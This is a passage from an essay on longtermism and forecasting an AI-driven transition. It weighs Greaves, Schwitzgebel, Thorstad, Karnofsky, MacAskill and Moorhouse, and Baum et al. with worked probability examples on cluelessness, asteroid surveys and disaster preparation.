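Tarsney's model doesn't address the transition directly. It starts in 3022, probably long after any transition, and its target outcome is only that an intelligent civilisation exists. Software that had displaced every human might well count as one. Tarsney considers a related worry, that a civilisation might survive but drift between good and bad values, so that saving it would have almost no expected value. He replies that the good and bad would have to balance almost exactly, which seems unlikely. But even if they don't balance, a decision-maker can still be stuck if she can't tell which is greater.

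### Reasons on both sides

Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that the effects of an act don't die away like ripples on a pond, though some philosophers have hoped they do. For example, someone who stops to help an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive. Everything those children and their descendants do is then partly an effect of helping her.

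The effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If each of 10,000 effects is equally likely to make the world one unit better or worse, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero, and this average distance grows with the number of effects.

Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance doesn't matter for decisions. Helping the woman might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might ignoring her, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. The unforeseeable effects therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping her and ignoring her.

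She is more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness, in which there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, possibly for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These later effects might be larger than the benefit to the children themselves.

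Slowing AI research is a similar case. It would give people more time to learn how to control AI systems, but it might also let a less careful country take the lead. If Hanson is right about the innovation pause, slowing research might delay human-level AI by centuries, which could be good or bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so an analyst can't ignore them on the assumption that they cancel out.

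Greaves considers using a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose reasonable estimates of the chance that a slowdown would improve the long-run future run from 40 to 60 per cent, and the possible gains and losses are equally large. Estimates above 50 per cent then favour a slowdown, and those below 50 per cent count against it. Under the most permissive rule she considers, either choice is acceptable, so the forecast gives no guidance. She also allows that people may have to settle on one estimate and act on it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a short reply, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. But the difference between the woman crossing the road and the bednets seems real, even if many cases fall in between.

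### A billion years or six hundred

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel makes the more sweeping argument that we can't be justified in believing that anything we do now will have a non-negligible good effect a billion or more years ahead. One of his reasons is that if there is any chance that our acts have infinitely many good and bad effects, their expected total is undefined. That problem would apply equally to comparing two charities over the next decade, so it is hardly an objection to long-run forecasts in particular.

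His argument from small probabilities is better. He generously assumes a 1 per cent chance that people nearly eliminate extinction risk and lock in good values, and then a 1 per cent chance of losing the benefit in each later million years. Even so, he calculates that the benefit, once achieved, has only a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting another billion years.

The calculation is right, but the same figures mean that the benefit would last 100 million years on average. Multiplying that by the initial 1 per cent gives an expected million years of benefit, nearly all of it before the billion-year mark. Anyone preparing for a transition can ignore the year one billion. Schwitzgebel supports planning several hundred years ahead, and thinks AI risk is worth taking seriously for its effects on our grandchildren and, much more speculatively, on people in six hundred years.

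Schwitzgebel earlier objected that humanity can't survive a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century for a million years. The blog post *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) disputes this objection. If the risk stays constant, he is plainly correct, since the chance of survival is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk soon falls to one in a million per century, the chance of survival is about 1 per cent.

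Schwitzgebel also claims that we can't tell whether even a nuclear war would have good or bad effects after a billion years. He imagines a war that has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone but frightens any survivors into cutting the later risk of extinction from 2 per cent per century to 1.9. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years would rise from 13.3 per cent to 14.0. He uses the example to show how easily anyone can attach numbers to a story about the far future, not to recommend war.

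The story is easier to criticise than he suggests. With his figures, the war improves humanity's chances only if the survivors stay more cautious for about 5,000 years, and few lessons from war have lasted even 500. Asking how long an effect would last can therefore rule out some stories, though it can't settle every dispute about AI policy.

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that long-run effects may sometimes determine what is best. His example is the American survey of near-Earth asteroids, which found about 95 per cent of those more than a kilometre wide for $70 million. Using a low estimate of 10¹³ future lives, he puts the cost at about $7 per future life saved. But he also expects an asteroid of this size to hit Earth only once every 6,000 centuries, with a one in a million chance of causing extinction, and these figures give a cost of about $42,000 per life. The best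 health charities save a life for several thousand dollars. Other estimates of future lives run as high as 10⁵⁵, though, and even 10¹⁵ would make the survey cheaper per life saved than those charities.

Thorstad thinks such cases are unusual. He argues that for most choices, the chance of a lasting effect shrinks quickly as the size of the effect grows. If the long-run effects of a choice follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than fifty is less than one in a million. Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper adds that we may be unable to predict the effects that do persist, and that we may not recognise the best option even when we have it. Thorstad still said in a talk on the paper that philanthropists who are free to choose any cause "could do far worse than funding a longtermist cause".

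His bell curve is a reasonable model for most decisions, because nothing makes their small effects permanent. A transition that fixed whatever values were dominant at the time would be an exception, because it could make small effects permanent. Preparing for one would resemble the asteroid survey in this respect, but astronomers know roughly how often asteroids strike, while estimates of the yearly chance of a transition are mostly guesswork.

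### Studying the path into the transition

Because of these difficulties, some forecasters focus on the years just before and during the transition. In his 2021 essay series "The Most Important Century", Karnofsky argues that this century could be the most important in history because AI that automates research might quickly lead to a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation.

One route is through what he calls digital people, who would be much like Hanson's ems and live in virtual environments. A digital person could send copies of herself into two careers and compare how they turned out, so social science might advance as fast as physics. But whoever controlled a virtual environment could make some of its rules impossible to change. Whether digital people lived well might therefore depend on protections written before many of these people existed.

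MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could accelerate research enough to produce a century of technical progress in a few years, and that people would then face a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions. At ten times the normal pace, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very rapid progress once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if AI doesn't speed up its own development and the growth of computing power stops soon.

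The best case for this work is that it concerns decisions people alive today may make, at a time when small differences could persist. Future AI systems might give better advice, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't leave every such problem to them.

A forecast of rapid technological progress would affect, for example, how soon governments should negotiate over resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or planets as territory, but leaves unclear who may own resources extracted there. At today's pace, there seems to be no hurry. But if technology made a century of progress, at today's pace, during ten years of talks, the leading country might have no reason to sign by the end. Governments would do better to start now, while none of them knows who will be ahead, even though the talks would waste some diplomats' time if rapid progress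 never came.

The weakness of this approach is that it depends on forecasts of how technology will affect society, which have a worse record than forecasts of technology itself. Urgency also does not mean that a foundation should spend all its money at once. If its investments grow by 5 per cent a year and the transition has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, waiting a year raises the expected amount it can spend before the transition by about 3 per cent. However, research that takes decades has to start early.

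### Studying where the path could end

Seth Baum and thirteen colleagues took the opposite approach in "Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" (2019). They describe four broad kinds of future:

- Status quo: civilisation stays much as it is.
- Catastrophe: some disaster does it great harm.
- Technological transformation: a breakthrough puts it on a fundamentally different course.
- Astronomical: it expands beyond Earth.

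"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" (Baum et al., 2019) considers four kinds of future: a continued status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation, and expansion into space. It argues that the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, if only because the sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable. It concludes that the other three all seem possible and that some present actions could affect which one happens. Whether people should take those actions depends partly on ethics. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible has a much stronger reason to favour expansion into space than someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering.

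The strongest argument for studying end states is that people who know only how to affect the transition may push it the wrong way. End states may also be easier to analyse than the route to them, at least where physical limits or competition narrow the possibilities.

This kind of study could change how a government prepares for disasters. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that civilisation collapses this century, and a 20 per cent chance that the survivors never rebuild it. A prevention programme that cuts the chance of collapse to 4.5 per cent reduces the chance of permanent loss by 0.1 percentage points. Stores of seeds, tools and manuals that halve the chance of failing to rebuild reduce it by 0.5 points. Prevention might save far more lives this century, but the stores would do five times as much for the distant future, and a government that studied only the causes of collapse could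 easily overlook them.

Most descriptions of end states are too vague to support a calculation like this, and people disagree about which ones are good. They agree much more about what to avoid, such as extinction or Bostrom's world of endless drudgery. If the transition may come within decades, it makes sense to spend more on guiding it, because that work loses its value afterward, while much of the work on ideal futures can wait. Someone who puts the yearly chance of the transition at 0.1 per cent has less reason to hurry and could reasonably spend more on deciding what to aim for.
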